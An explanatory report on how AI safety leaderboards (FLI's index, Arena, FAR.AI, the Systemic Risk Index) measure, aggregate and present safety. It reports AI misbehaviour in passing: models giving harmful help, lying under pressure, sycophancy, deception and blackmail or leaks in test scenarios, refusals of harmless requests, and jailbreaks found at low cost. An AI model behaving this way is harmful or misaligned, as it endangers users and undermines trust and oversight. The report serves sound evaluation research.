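# How the design of AI safety leaderboards shapes beliefs about model safety

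## What safety leaderboards are and what readers infer from them

A safety leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, or the companies that build them, by a measure its makers present as safety. Research groups and nonprofits publish these tables so that people who don't read technical reports can compare developers. Several now exist, and their rankings sometimes differ.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies' safety practices in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first with 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, equivalent to a C+. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while Mistral came last with 0.33.

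A reader may conclude from this ranking that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI, or much safer than Mistral, that its models are safe enough to use, or simply that they are safe. News coverage shows how much readings of one table can differ. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, began by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world", citing the experts, and then turned to the panel's criticism of its military work. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported both Anthropic's first place and the failure of the whole industry. The headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) omitted the ranking.

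### The kinds of table

Many safety leaderboards average scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. These include tests of whether a model will help with hazardous biology questions and how easily a user can pressure it into giving false answers. Stanford University's HELM Safety also reports benchmark results, including results on fairness and resistance to harmful behavior.

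The Future of Life Institute relies on expert grades instead, and it grades companies, not individual models. Its reviewers look at benchmark results, including those from HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety, so agreement between those leaderboards and the institute's index is not fully independent confirmation.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tests the safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitors) that are supposed to stop a model from producing dangerous output. Its staff attacked four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to break xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. None of the attacks broke Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated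 that breaking them would cost more than $14,000.

An adjustable dashboard lets readers make some of the design choices themselves. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built one, the Systemic Risk Index, for the group EuroSafeAI and describe it in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. It draws on 19 public benchmarks and 18 models. Readers can switch between average and worst-case results or change how heavily a model's general capability counts.

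Arena, by contrast, ranks models by visitors' votes for the answer they prefer, and voters need not consider safety. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which preference votes rewarded apparent helpfulness and only weakly constrained honesty and safety. Arena is still relevant to safety leaderboards because critics have examined its method in detail and because safety tables build on it. For example, the Future of Life Institute used Arena's April 11, 2026 ranking when choosing which companies to grade.

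### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and receives two answers, labeled only A and B, from models the platform picks. The visitor then votes for one, declares a tie, or rejects both with a button marked "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Only votes on anonymous models count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and some of those models are unreleased ones that developers are testing under code names. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) favored pairs over marks out of ten, reasoning that a large crowd of strangers would never apply one grading scheme consistently, whereas anyone can say which of two answers is better.

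The votes become ratings through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of 1952 for contests between pairs. It gives each contestant one number, *R*, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a lead of 400 points on this scale means odds of about ten to one. Arena applies the formula in reverse, finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If B beats a third model, C, by the same margin, A ends up about 141 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, even if the two have never been compared directly. A tie counts as half a win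 and half a loss. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained these rules when the project gave up Elo, the chess rating system, which gives recent games more weight than old ones. That weighting suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but most AI models stay fixed after release.

The gaps at the top of the real table are much smaller than 70 points. On November 22, 2026, after 9.2 million votes on 427 models, Arena (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A seven-point lead means a 51% chance that a voter prefers Carbon. The model in tenth place, with 1,501, should win about 46% of votes against Carbon.

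The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change these predictions. A high rating therefore shows only that voters prefer a model's answers to other models' answers, not whether the answers are good. Voters can mark both answers as bad, but a statistical model of wins and losses has no obvious place for those votes. The analysis of Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves them out.

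### From a model's response to a reader's belief

All these tables are many steps removed from anything a model did. The steps are easiest to trace in the Systemic Risk Index, because Emmerson and colleagues publish the intermediate numbers.

A safety leaderboard score starts with a test item, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. The model responds, and a grader, usually another AI model with a written rubric, scores the response. Averaged over many items, the scores for Anthropic's models were 94.4 on a benchmark of direct requests for chemical or biological harm and 77.0 on one whose requests are specific enough to be of practical use to an attacker. These two results combine into a score of 85.7 for the category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Combining that with the scores for the three other categories gives an aggregate score of 73.5. A reader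 who sees only the aggregate can't tell that the models did worse on the more practical requests.

A different sample of items would have produced a somewhat different number, so the next step is to estimate the uncertainty. This is usually done with a confidence interval, a range computed from the sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The overview table of the Systemic Risk Index lists 73.5 without an interval. Arena includes intervals. In one snapshot, the fourth-place model had a rating of 1,507, plus or minus 6, and a possible rank from third to tenth.

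Sorting then converts scores into ranks, which don't show how far apart the scores are. In the Future of Life Institute's table, Google DeepMind in third place leads Meta in fourth by 0.69 grade points, while the Chinese developer Z.ai in fifth leads Alibaba Cloud in sixth by only 0.01.

A designer then decides whether a score of 73.5 appears as a number, a B+ or a colored cell, and which details stay hidden until a visitor clicks. Finally, readers arrive with their own idea of what "safe" means, which may have little to do with the test items. Care at a late step cannot make up for a mistake at an early one, so a narrow interval around a score does not help if the test measures the wrong property.

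### Four beliefs and the evidence each one needs

A reader can form a belief from a safety leaderboard about order (A is safer than B), distance (A is much safer than B), level (A is safe enough) or coverage (A is safe in general).

The least demanding inference from a leaderboard is that one entry is better than another. It requires that the makers judged both entries in the same way, that they measured the property the reader cares about, and that the gap is larger than chance or a grader's arbitrary choice could produce. Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud fails the last condition. If one reviewer had given Z.ai an F instead of a D- in a single domain, that grade would have fallen by 0.7 points. With at most seven grades per domain and six domains, Z.ai's overall score would have fallen by at least 0.017, which is more than its published lead. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is much less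 sensitive to a single changed grade, but outsiders cannot tell how reliable it is because the Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades, and therefore the extent of the reviewers' disagreement, confidential.

Readers can tell how far apart two models or companies are in safety only if the score's units mean something. Anthropic's 2.66 is about twice Meta's 1.32, but that doesn't make Anthropic twice as safe, because the numbers are just letter grades converted to points by a school convention. Arena's points translate into chances of winning a vote, but the votes reflect preference rather than safety. FAR.AI's dollar figures come closest to measuring a real distance in safety. Going from $58 to more than $14,000 multiplies the attacker's cost by over 240, at least for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools.

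A ranking alone doesn't show whether any model is safe, because one comes first even when all of them are dangerous. The Center for AI Safety called Claude Opus 4.5 "the safest frontier model" in late 2025 based on its score of 33.6, but it would still have ranked first if every model on the list had scored twice as badly. To judge that a system is safe enough, a reader needs a threshold tied to a tolerable amount of harm, and results from conditions like those in which the system will run. Some leaderboards provide part of this. The Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers to grade against absolute standards, and the highest-graded company earned a C+. In existential safety, which concerns preparation for extreme risks from future systems, the highest grade was a D+. FAR.AI publishes a minimal standard along with its ranking but describes it as a floor, and says that withstanding all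 its attacks, as two models did, is "not a certificate of safety".

The belief that a leaderboard covers all of safety requires the most evidence, but it is probably the easiest to form, because the word "safety" at the top of a page has no clear limits. Justifying it would require tests that span all the harms the reader has in mind, or agreement among leaderboards that use different methods. The Future of Life Institute states that its indicators do not cover every dimension of safety. For example, it cannot assess how much companies spend to protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

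The Systemic Risk Index covers the same nine companies as the institute's index. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both tables, and their models were also the two that held up in FAR.AI's tests, which is some reason to think that their position does not depend on one choice of method. xAI, by contrast, ranks third in the overview of the Systemic Risk Index with a C+ but seventh in the institute's index with an F, and its Grok 4.5 was the easiest of FAR.AI's four models to break. Each of these results may be correct for what was measured, but no single one is enough to conclude that xAI is fairly safe, or unsafe, in general.

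### What is known about actual readers

There is very little direct evidence on whether readers keep these beliefs apart. Emmerson and colleagues let 21 volunteers explore the Systemic Risk Index freely and then asked them to rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that they understood what the score represents. Only 10 did so for the statement that they understood what it does *not* represent, the lowest count for any statement. Twelve agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one aggregate score is not enough to call an organization safe. This fits the suspicion that people grasp a score more readily than its limits. But the volunteers were a convenience sample reporting their own understanding, and nobody checked what they would have concluded from the table.

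Jung and colleagues watched ten people with professional or comparable academic experience of AI choose a model using an interactive version of the Arena ranking, which lets users select and weight the topics that matter to them. Some changed their minds. One participant, who had thought Claude Opus was the best model, found that Gemini Pro did better on the chosen topics. Another dismissed a 100% win rate because it rested on too few votes. But the participants were experienced, had a researcher on the call, and were choosing a model for its usefulness rather than judging its safety. Neither study randomly assigned readers to different designs of the same table, which would be needed to show that a design changed a belief.

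Experiments of that sort are easier to find in two older fields. Researchers have tested how people read hospital rankings, which also reduce complicated institutions to a sorted list based on noisy samples, and how people read error bars and other pictures of uncertainty. Their results apply to AI leaderboards by inference, more reliably for some questions than for others. The subject of a table probably has little effect on whether readers overlook an interval printed beside a score, but it may greatly affect how much weight they give to first place. A patient picks one hospital from a short list, while a legislator may be reading a safety leaderboard to judge an entire industry.

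## Choosing what the table measures

The makers of a safety leaderboard have to decide which property it will rank before they collect any results. Measurement specialists call this property the construct, to distinguish it from the test score. On safety leaderboards, "safety" can refer to at least three constructs: a model's tendency to do harm, the strength of its safeguards, and the practices of the company that built it. Some readers add a fourth, users' preferences, when they treat a high rank on Arena as a sign of general quality.

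### The constructs behind the word

A model's tendency to do harm is how often it responds harmfully when a request or situation invites it to. Most benchmarks of dangerous requests measure this, as does the Systemic Risk Index. If every model faces the same items, the results can support the belief that model A is safer than model B for the harms tested, and the difference in their failure rates gives some idea of how much safer. The failure rate alone can't establish whether A is safe enough, because that also depends on how often people make such requests and how much damage a harmful answer does.

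The strength of safeguards is the effort an attacker needs to get harmful output from a model that would normally refuse. A model may refuse every plain request for help with a weapon and still provide it when an attacker uses a simple trick, so a low tendency to do harm doesn't imply strong safeguards. FAR.AI's estimates of attack costs can support beliefs about order and distance, and a limited belief about level, for example that a model would probably withstand an attacker with a few hundred dollars and FAR.AI's tools. They don't measure harm that happens without an attacker, such as a chatbot encouraging a distressed user to hurt themselves.

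A company's practices include testing models before release, setting rules for dangerous capabilities and protecting whistleblowers. These practices matter partly because they will affect future models, which no benchmark can test yet. Evidence about them can show whether one company takes more precautions than another and whether those precautions meet a stated standard. It can't show how a current model behaves, since a careful company can still release a flawed model.

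Users' preferences support a belief about safety only if voters tend to favor safer answers, and the evidence is mostly against that.

None of these constructs is broad enough to justify the belief that a model or company is safe in general.

### What goes into the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index mainly measures company practices, using 37 indicators. The table groups the indicators by domain and shows the grades for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the three companies whose positions differ most between this index and the Systemic Risk Index.

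| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents, military use | C | D- | F |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Risk thresholds, mitigation, oversight | C | C- | D |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for extreme risks, safety research | D | F | F |
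| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record | C- | D+ | F |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published system prompts, incident reporting, positions on regulation | B- | D+ | D |

The institute's staff gathered evidence until June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Each reviewer then graded the companies in the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores.

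Only four of the 37 indicators are sets of benchmarks that test how models behave. All four belong to the Current Harms domain, which also covers watermarking, user privacy and, new in this edition, serious incidents and military use. The domain's grade therefore combines how models behave in tests, what happens after their release, and which customers a company accepts.

Other indicators concern what a company discloses or endorses. One, under Information Sharing, is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A reader who opposes such a ban may not see a refusal to sign the statement as evidence of poor safety.

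The institute acknowledges that its reliance on public information makes weak practices hard to distinguish from poor disclosure, and that it can't verify what companies report about themselves. It expects its benchmarks and incident records to understate real harm, because they miss effects such as AI-associated psychosis and the erosion of users' independent thinking. It also attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative, so their scores for company practices partly reflect national rules.

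### Two rankings of the same nine companies

Emmerson and colleagues ranked the same nine companies in September 2026 by how their models behaved on benchmarks. The two tables put them in these positions:

| Company | AI Safety Index | Systemic Risk Index | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
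| Z.ai | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 7 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, summarizes how well two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. With *d* for each difference in rank and *n* for the number of companies, the calculation is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{9 \times 80} = 0.75$$

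Two random orders of nine companies would agree this well only once or twice in a hundred tries. But the agreement comes entirely from the top two and the bottom two. If we rank the five middle companies only against each other, the squared differences still add up to 30, and ρ falls to 1 − 180/120, or −0.5. Five companies are too few to show that the tables tend to put the middle in opposite orders, but there is no sign that they agree about it.

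xAI accounts for much of the disagreement, and without it ρ for the other eight companies is 0.88. The institute's reviewers failed xAI in Current Harms after reports that its Grok chatbot had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale and that people had used it to make nude images of others, including minors. The Systemic Risk Index has no category for this. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and on cyberattacks xAI's models scored 71.2, above OpenAI's 67.9. A model can be good at declining requests for help with hacking and still belong to a product that does serious harm in another way. The institute also found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, which a test of Grok's answers would not reveal. xAI's third place is fragile in any case, since it leads Z.ai by only 0.3 points.

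Meta came fourth in the institute's index because it has published a more detailed safety framework and discloses more than the companies below it. In Current Harms, the domain that includes the model benchmarks, Meta got a D-, and only xAI and Mistral did worse. That is close to its seventh place in the Systemic Risk Index. The two tables also agree more closely overall when they measure more similar things. If we replace the institute's overall scores with its Current Harms grades and again leave out xAI, the correlation between the tables rises from 0.88 to 0.93.

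A company's rank can also depend on which of its models are tested. Emmerson and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the small Llama 3.1 8B, but not its newer Muse Spark models. Google's score comes from Gemini 3.6 Flash, a lighter model, and Gemma 4 31B, whose weights anyone can download. The institute, by contrast, looks at benchmark results for each company's flagship model.

Both tables can be right because they measure different things. Someone choosing a model that must decline requests for help with cyberattacks should give more weight to the Systemic Risk Index. The institute's index is better evidence for an official deciding which developers need closer supervision.

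### What safety benchmarks test

Even a table that measures only model behavior depends on which behavior its benchmarks test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classified 170 (81%) as testing only for risks that researchers already understand, such as known types of bias or fixed attack prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of familiar failures, and only two look for problems that nobody had anticipated. They describe these counts as indicative because they classified the benchmarks by hand.

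In 143 of the benchmarks (68%), the model answers a single message, although people often have long conversations with AI or let it act on its own. The main or only result of 166 (79%) is a pass rate, which would count a mild insult and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Only 72 specify which risks they leave out. Without that information, a reader could believe that a score covers all of safety.

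A pass rate also doesn't reflect how often a risk arises. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real conversations that contain the relevant kind of request. On one benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm appeared in 0.05% and sexual content in 5.93%. Their method therefore gives about one failure per 91,000 queries for self-harm and one per 110 for sexual content, a difference of more than 800 times. (The paper reports a much lower rate for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula and inputs.) Self-harm could still be the worse problem, because a single bad answer about it may do far more damage.

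The same researchers also tested how models respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate relies on rough assumptions about usage, but it shows that two models can be equally likely to do harm yet differ greatly in the total harm they may do. A leaderboard for parents choosing a chatbot should probably show how likely each model is to do harm, whereas a regulator may care more about the total.

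Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. They ask benchmark makers to list the risks they leave out, search for failures nobody has predicted, justify their severity scales and report uncertainty. They also want makers to define each construct, explain whose values it reflects, record exact model versions, and revise tests with the communities that face the harm.

The Systemic Risk Index follows some of this advice. Emmerson and colleagues reworded published test items and also placed them in simulated deployments, with documents and a conversation history. The change of setting changed how the models ranked. On the original items, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.9. In the simulated deployments, Qwen fell to 64.3 while GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 88.1. But rewriting an item can change what it measures. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still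 tested the original harm, but only 67% of the items about manipulation did.

### Safety scores that follow capability

More capable models do better on many safety benchmarks, so it is hard to tell whether a higher score reflects work on safety or just a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named their paper *Safetywashing* after the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination on which the models differ most. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' benchmark scores. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the capability scores and the results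 on each safety benchmark.

The correlation with model capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. More capable models tended to do worse at avoiding sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer (−0.67), and on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behavior in text adventure games (−0.50). These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier and may not hold for current ones.

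A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that a more capable model may cause fewer accidents, although a malicious user could also do more damage with it. The problem is that a company may cite a higher score as evidence of its safety work when much of the gain came from training a larger model. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability.

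Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. Capability benchmarks with the same label usually did, but safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Those labeled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability than with each other.

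In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must then say who is strong. The correct response is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This matters for leaderboards because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that developers publish. The result may depend on the type of question, however. Ren and colleagues had earlier found a negative correlation with capability for BBQ's ambiguous questions and a strong positive one for questions whose text supplies the answer.

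Two benchmarks were also more likely to rank models alike if they used the same scoring method, such as multiple choice or an AI grader, than if they were meant to measure the same concept. Averaging several benchmarks that share a scoring method may therefore count the same quirk of that method several times. Desai and colleagues don't take weak agreement as proof of bad tests, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently.

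*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether capability explains the safety of AI agents, which use tools and take actions. Capability, measured by two knowledge tests, had a correlation of 0.60 with success in customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the researchers expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, though this estimate was too uncertain to rule out −0.44. Models with similar capability but different developers also differed in safety. Capability therefore has no single effect on safety that a leaderboard's makers could subtract from every score.

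Low capability can also look like safety. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, gives an agent harmful tasks and scores how much of each one it completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest of 18 models by this measure, but it had the second-lowest score on a difficult science test, so its rank may reflect incompetence as much as restraint. On another benchmark, R-Judge, where models judge whether records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe, it came last at recognizing the safe ones.

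R-Judge has a different weakness. About 52.7% of its records are unsafe, so a program that labels everything unsafe finds every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. The benchmark's main measure, F1, combines these two rates:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.69$$

This is better than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored. A similar problem affects tables that reward refusals. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Leaderboard makers can easily check where an imaginary model that always refuses, or always answers "unsafe", would rank. They can also show a capability score beside the safety score. The adjustable capability setting in the Systemic Risk Index goes further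 by counting capability against a model, on the grounds that a more capable one could do more damage.

### What a high place on Arena says about safety

A high rank on Arena is weak evidence that a model is safe, and for some kinds of request it may even be evidence against its safety. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between Arena ratings and capability, so the ranking partly reflects capability, which has no consistent relationship with safety.

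Voters can reward only what they notice, and they see answers only to the questions they ask. About 30% of the prompts that Jung and colleagues analyzed concerned software and AI. When exactly one of two answers to a math problem was correct, voters chose it only 74% of the time. People who overlook an error in a problem with a definite answer will probably also miss a subtle falsehood in medical advice, although the study did not test this.

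When the safe response is a refusal, voters tend to punish it. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 Arena votes, in which a model's win rate fell from 36% to 8% when it refused on ethical grounds. That study did not adjust for differences between the prompts that models refused and those they answered, so the refusals may not explain the whole gap. To address this, Kireyev compared nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and measured whether users continued the conversation rather than how they voted. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, users were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect.

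People may even prefer a false answer to no answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Explaining an occasional refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91, but made-up answers still scored higher. A developer trying to climb a preference ranking therefore has a reason to make its model refuse less and guess more.

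Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, studied ten AI agents that each turned the same base model into an assistant. In blind votes like Arena's, the longer answer won 72% of the time when voters picked a winner. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models gained in popularity relative to a common reference model, after adjustment for length and formatting. But one model's score for harmful help on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of dangerous requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions never mentioned safety. The result shows that a model can become much more willing to help with harmful requests during a round of training meant to please its users, though a single model out of ten doesn't show that training on votes usually makes models more dangerous.

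## Combining test results into a single score

Most leaderboard makers combine each model's test results into one aggregate score. The formula they use, the aggregation rule, determines the amount of compensation, meaning how far a good result on one test can make up for a bad result on another. Two leaderboards can run the same tests on the same models and rank them differently because their rules allow different amounts of compensation.

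### Four aggregation rules

Suppose model A scores 95, 95 and 20 on three tests where 100 is the safest possible result, and model B scores 68 on all three. Four rules for combining scores $x_1$ to $x_n$ are:

$$\text{Arithmetic mean} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n}$$

$$\text{Geometric mean} = (x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n)^{1/n}$$

$$\text{Closeness to the ideal point} = 100 - \sqrt{\frac{(100-x_1)^2 + \dots + (100-x_n)^2}{n}}$$

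$$\text{Minimum} = \text{the lowest of } x_1, \dots, x_n$$

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Third score A needs to tie with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 68 | 14 |
| Geometric mean | 56.5 | 68 | 35 |
| Closeness to the ideal point | 53.6 | 68 | 45 |
| Minimum | 20 | 68 | 68 |

A beats B under the arithmetic mean but loses under the other three rules. The last column shows how far each rule lets A's two scores of 95 make up for its weak one. Under the arithmetic mean, A could score as low as 14 on its weak test and still tie with B. Under the minimum, A would need 68 on that test to tie, however high its other scores were.

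The arithmetic mean gives every point the same weight, wherever a model gains or loses it. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so a fall from 20 to 10 lowers it as much as a fall from 90 to 45, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. The third formula squares each shortfall from the ideal point, which is a perfect result on every test. A's shortfall of 80 points therefore adds 6,400 to the sum, while its two shortfalls of 5 add 25 each. The minimum does not let high scores offset a low one at all, but it ignores every result except the lowest, so a model that scored 20 on all three tests would tie with A.

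### Six unlike tests in one average

The Center for AI Safety uses the arithmetic mean for its Risk Index, in which lower scores are safer. The Future of Life Institute copied the index's individual test scores on May 15, 2026, into the evidence for its reviewers. These are the results for three of the models:

| Test | What raises the score | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
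| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to attacks on AI agents | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | Answering hazardous virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | Stated confidence that doesn't match accuracy on expert questions | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 |
| Machiavelli | Deception in text-based games | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
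| TextQuests Harm | Wanton harm in text adventure games | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 |
| **Average** | | **34.8** | **42.3** | **47.1** |

The six tests cover problems as different as overconfidence on exam questions and willingness to answer dangerous virology questions. According to the Future of Life Institute, all six have a low correlation with general capability, which guards against the safetywashing that Ren and colleagues described. Overconfidence can also do harm when people rely on a model's answers. But six tests can all be unrelated to capability without measuring the same thing. The average gives ten points of overconfidence the same weight as ten points of willingness to answer dangerous virology questions, and few people would accept that exchange if asked directly.

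GPT-5.5's ranking shows how strong results on some tests can compensate for a weak one. The model did almost twice as badly as Grok 4.3 on the virology test but ranks higher overall because it did much better at resisting attacks and staying honest under pressure. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #72*, the newsletter issue that covered GPT-5.5's release, reported the model's rank and named virology as its biggest weakness. Readers who saw only the average would not know about this weakness, and those worried mainly about biological weapons might prefer Grok.

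The same virology test accounts for 7.0 of the 7.5 points by which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the index.

Leaving out one test at a time shows how much the models' ranking depends on the choice of tests. The next table shows the effect for the seven models with results on all six tests.

| Model | All six tests | Without Agent Red Teaming | Without virology | Without MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
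| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 32.9 | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 33.9 | 48.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 38.5 | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 54.5 | 50.3 | 45.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 55.6 | 49.3 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 54.1 | 52.3 | 65.8 |
| Mistral Large | 69.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 71.4 |

Opus 4.7 stays first and Mistral Large last no matter which test is removed. Removing either Agent Red Teaming or MASK moves Grok ahead of GPT-5.5 into second place, while removing the virology test drops Grok to fourth. Removing any one of the other three tests, including the exam questions, the strangest test in the set, changes no position.

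The ranking also depends on the rule used to combine the results. If a model does at least as well as another on every test and better on some, no sensible rule will rank it lower. But this settles only three of the 21 pairs among the seven models: GPT-5.5 beats DeepSeek, and Grok and Gemini both beat Mistral. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each win three tests. For the other 18 pairs, somebody has to decide which failures matter more, and there is no agreed method for doing so. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that improving one dimension of responsible AI can worsen another, and that no framework exists for managing these trade-offs.

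Ranking the seven models by their worst result happens to give the same order as ranking them by their average, apart from a tie for last place, but the scores look much more alarming. GPT-5.5's score rises from 42 to 84. A geometric mean of the published scores, where lower is safer, would put Grok slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, at 34.5 to 35.0, because Grok's 3.9 on TextQuests lowers its mean. On such a scale, a geometric mean gives extra weight to a model's best results instead of its worst. Subtracting each score from 100 first, so that higher is safer, shifts that extra weight to the worst results, and GPT-5.5 then leads Grok by 51 to 44. Anyone who wants a geometric mean to expose weaknesses therefore needs to check which way the scale runs.

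### Missing results

An average also needs a rule for tests a model didn't take. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max has no result for Agent Red Teaming, and its published average of 56.3 covers the other five tests. That would put it fifth of eight models, ahead of Gemini and DeepSeek. But most models did badly on Agent Red Teaming, which lowered their averages but not Qwen's. On the five tests all eight models took, Qwen comes seventh.

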